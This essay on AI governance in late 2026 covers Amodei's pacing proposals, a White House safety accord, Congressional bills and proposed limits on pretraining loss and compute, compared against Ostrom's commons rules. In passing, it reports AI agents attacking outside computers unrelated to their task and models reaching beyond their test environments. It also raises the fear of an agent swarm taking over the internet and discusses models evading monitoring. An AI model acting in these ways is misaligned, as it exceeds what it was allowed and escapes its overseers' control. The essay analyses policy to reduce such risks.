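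The replacement argument on its own also sets no limit on how much danger a company may create. Suppose its system had a 60 per cent chance of killing everyone and its rival's had an 80 per cent chance. By the same reasoning as before, the company should carry on, because stopping would raise the chance of disaster from 70 to 80 per cent. Few people would accept that conclusion, and Amodei apparently doesn't, since he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Anthropic's old policy was meant to specify in advance when it would have to pause, but the new one leaves more of that decision to the company's judgement at the time.

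## What an agreement among AI developers needs, and what has been agreed

The villagers of Törbel knew which families could use the pasture, had an official count the cows and fined anyone who sent too many. Ostrom found similar rules in most of the systems that lasted. AI developers who wanted to slow down together would need similar arrangements, and in the autumn of 2026 companies and governments began to propose and build parts of them. Most of what they have built concerns how carefully each company handles its own models, not how fast the industry moves.

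### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Dario Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons: AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computers unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

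His first step is for every frontier company to give outside evaluators the same ongoing access that employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished models. Banks sometimes have government supervisors in their offices for similar reasons. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. They would need government help to do this legally. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that anyone can verify that both sides comply.

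The first step binds only Anthropic, which volunteered, and the other two don't bind anyone. Evaluators had started work at Anthropic by the end of November. Amodei wants governments to require the same of other companies. Until they do, Anthropic could end the arrangement by itself, as it ended its promise to pause. Evaluators don't slow any company down, but the other two steps depend on them, because a company can't match its rivals' restraint unless someone can check it.

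Amodei thinks the pause that researchers called for in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time could hardly deceive anyone or act on their own, which left little to study. He now believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. The delay Anthropic has announced is much shorter, at six weeks.

In his November essay, Amodei outlined a law with five parts. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and let evaluators work inside the company. They would also have to obey a speed limit that prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people in control, and manage the pace of frontier AI development more generally. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei adds that people should still be able to sue a company that obeys the law but carelessly causes harm.

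Mowshowitz agrees, but doubts that lawsuits alone would make companies careful enough. No company could pay for a large enough disaster.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI of every kind, and the same day he ordered federal agencies to use it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia.

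Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control and audit:

1. Internal controls track what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
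3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord leaves room for turning its measures into law later, but it creates no legal duties now. Trump told reporters it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

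These audits could prevent harm. Three of the signatories had already disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond their test environments, and an outside auditor might find such faults sooner. But a company could meet all four requirements and still make its models more capable as fast as it liked.

### Congress, China and Britain

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December, none of which is law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate frontier models and block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That may be late, because companies use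 their newest models for their own research first.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable if their models do unintended harm to outsiders. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, but the danger Amodei described in September was 6 to 12 months away.

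The White House took steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei applauded this and wants more cooperation with China on safety, as well as continued export controls. Trump rejected calls for a slowdown the same month because he feared losing ground to China. A hotline would let each government warn the other about accidents, but it would not require either to slow down.

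On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants to use the position to secure a "Manchester Compact", according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 includes both the United States and China, whereas Amodei's group of democracies would leave out China. So far the compact is a list of themes with no signatories, and the list does not include a limit on the speed of AI development.

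### What an agreement would limit

Törbel's winter rule was easy to apply because neighbours could see how much hay a family had. AI developers have not agreed on anything equivalent.

An obvious candidate is the computing power used to train a model, since chips are expensive and large data centres are hard to hide. California's law on frontier AI defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. In December, however, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, revealed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had been trained with fewer operations than this, including some that had advanced the frontier.

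A fixed limit on training also weakens as methods improve. If methods became three times as efficient every year, then after two years a company could use 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model that would have needed nine times as many at the start. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) warns that many plans for an international agreement assume inspectors only need to watch the largest groups of chips, but smaller groups may soon be enough to build dangerous systems, if they are not already. One reply points out that Kaplan's statement covered only "most" of the models, so Anthropic's strongest may have used more computing power.

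Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI had suggested a different measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Its loss on each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The average over a whole text is the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. A lower loss means better predictions, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

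Pachocki expects models to gain "further transformative capabilities" once this figure reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test, and he expects current ways of monitoring models to work less well by then. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his proposal for common limits, based partly on loss, that developers would promise not to cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a replacement for today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

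AI developers may not have long to agree. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined the figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A drop from 0.70 to 0.68 would take eleven months at the earlier rate and about seven weeks at the new one.

Kaplan welcomed the idea but found three drawbacks. One is that pretraining loss doesn't reflect what a model learns afterwards from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for tasks such as solving problems and writing working code. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but Anthropic scores their overall capabilities at 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137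 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first.

A limit on pretraining could also push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more likely to produce models that behave in ways people don't intend. Anthropic uses thousands of environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan's other objection is that a company could easily make its loss look worse. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z assigns zero probability to every word containing it, so its loss is infinite, although it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot this trick, but subtler ones might be hard to tell from ordinary changes in training.

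Losses per token can mislead even when companies report them honestly. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic divides text into more tokens than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. If one company's system divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other's into 170, their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.71, and the second model looks much closer to the limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would solve this particular problem.

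Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep finding better methods that the limit barred them from using. If the limit ended or a company broke it, capabilities could jump, and someone who stole the methods could use them in the meantime. They still think a limit on loss would help, because it would gain time and could improve with experience.

### Limiting research instead of models

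Researchers use chips for both experiments and training, and 凤凰网 reports that Kaplan still considers computing power possibly the most important resource for AI research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) therefore propose limiting the share of a company's computing power used to make models more capable. That share, which is much the same quantity as the one labs choose in Gan's model, falls from 66 to 20 per cent in their illustration, and more than half of the computing power goes to customers.

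Each company would record what all its chips were doing and publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks. The summary would describe, say, 30 projects that the company had classed as something other than capability research, picked at random in proportion to their computing power. If a tenth of that computing power really went to capability research, the chance that the sample missed all of it would be

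0.9<sup>30</sup> ≈ 4 per cent.

If only a fiftieth did, the chance would be about 55 per cent. The descriptions would also have to be truthful, so Dean and Larsen want an outside auditor to check the records. They think a company could cheat the basic version of the scheme, but that extra checks could keep the error to about 6 per cent.

It is also hard to define capability research. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and more useful. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) point out that the simplest rule would be to count everything an AI company does. That rule would also limit safety work and outsiders' access to models, so they exclude some activities. They accept that their definition will wrongly count some harmless work, because they think letting capability research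 through would be worse.

The choice of measure affects companies differently. Suppose the leader has 10 units of computing power and a rival has 4. If both cut capability research from 66 to 20 per cent, the leader's falls from 6.6 units to 2 and the rival's from 2.6 to 0.8, so the leader still does two and a half times as much as its rival. Under a common limit on loss, the leader would reach the limit first and have to wait while its rival caught up. Companies could therefore agree that they should all slow down but disagree about how.

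Kaplan would track three things besides loss: what a model can do after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The third is closest to what the signatories of the July employees' statement fear, but outsiders can hardly measure it without access to a company's internal work.

A waiting period before a company uses a new model in its own research would be easier to check, because an evaluator would mainly need to compare dates. Anthropic plans to wait 14 days. If a company produced a new frontier model every 12 weeks and did nothing useful during the wait, each cycle would take 14 weeks, and progress would slow by about a seventh.

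### How this compares with Ostrom's conditions

The next table applies the main conditions from Ostrom's list to a limit on the pace of AI.

| Condition | What it would mean for AI developers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Known members** | A list of the companies the limit covers | Six American companies have signed the accord, and no Chinese ones |
| **Rules that fit** | A limit on something closely related to the danger | Several proposals, none adopted by the industry |
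| **Monitoring** | Outsiders check each company, and the others learn the result | Evaluators work inside Anthropic, and the accord calls for outside auditors |
| **Graduated penalties** | A small cost for a first breach and larger ones later | None |
| **A way to settle disputes** | A judge whom all the companies accept | None |
| **Recognition by the state** | The law lets companies agree on limits | The White House supports the accord, but competition law still applies |

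Monitoring has advanced furthest, but it doesn't yet serve all the parties as it did in Törbel, where the official who counted cows worked for the whole village. Under the accord, an auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, so a rival may never learn what the auditor found. This arrangement might be enough to make one company safer, but conditional restraint depends on rivals noticing quickly when a company speeds up.

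Companies would soon argue about whether an odd training method was a trick or whether a project counted as safety research, and Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki names nobody to settle such disputes. An agreement would also need someone to decide penalties. The three proposals in Congress would let a regulator block dangerous models, which is a severe penalty for a late report or a small error in the records. A milder first penalty would be to make the company wait longer before using its next model internally. Dean and Larsen suggest putting the figures into reports that companies already have a legal duty to get right, so that false figures would carry a penalty from the start.

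The accord also gives companies little protection under antitrust law if they go beyond standards and agree to limit output. It is voluntary, so it doesn't change the Sherman Act, and private customers can sue even if the government approves, as four subscribers did in September.

Ostrom's list doesn't address people who are affected by the rules but have no say in them, a problem that matters more for AI than it did in Törbel. She wanted most of the people who live under the rules to have a say in them, and in the village these were largely the same people who depended on the pasture. The companies that signed the accord will write its standards together, but a disaster would also harm people who have no part in writing them. Rules that suited every developer could still leave the public with more risk than it would accept.

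An agreement doesn't have to meet every condition at the start. Törbel's villagers excluded outsiders in 1483 and adopted their winter rule 34 years later, and the accord is barely two months old. But AI developers may have less time than the villagers did, because AI development could become seven times faster in a year, which overgrazing doesn't usually do.

### Who answers for the overall pace

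Each company's directors are responsible for its own models, but no one is yet responsible for how fast the companies move as a group. If five boards each accept a 0.5 per cent chance a year that their company's work causes a disaster, everyone faces a combined chance of about 2.5 per cent a year. No board approved that figure, and each could pass an honest audit.

Trump would leave the task to the companies. They understand their systems best and can act within weeks, and recent events offer some support for this view. OpenAI published its loss figures although they helped its competitors, a drawback that Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Twelve days later, Kaplan published Anthropic's in return. Exchanges like this let rivals see each other's progress without waiting for a law. But neither company accepted a limit by publishing its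 figures, and either can stop at any time.

Karpf, who objects to self-regulation, argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes companies' incentives. Amodei's proposed law would also give government much of the task of regulating AI companies.

Most of the leading AI developers are American, so the US government could limit them all without asking any other country to sign an agreement, an advantage that Barrett's climate negotiators lacked. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, think it may be good to start with national limits. They add that these limits would slow China too, since Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models and could steal better methods only if Americans had developed them. This effect would be weaker for companies that rely mainly on their own research.

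But a regulator with the power to limit speed would not have to use it. A regulator in the Commerce Department would answer to the president, and the current president wants to stay ahead of China. Congress could write the conditions for a slowdown into the law, for example by forbidding companies to cross a given limit until independent evaluators confirmed that the resulting models could be monitored. The law would then depend on a good measure, and a fixed measure could soon be out of date.

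Others want governments to set the pace together. The employees who signed the July statement asked for American support for an international effort, and *AI 2040*, an earlier plan by Lifland and several colleagues, puts international coordination before serious domestic regulation. A treaty could cover developers that no single country can reach, but it would take time to negotiate and would need inspections that work even when a dangerous model needs relatively little computing power. Even so, if an American limit delayed American companies by longer than their lead over Chinese ones, the limit would probably last only with China's agreement.
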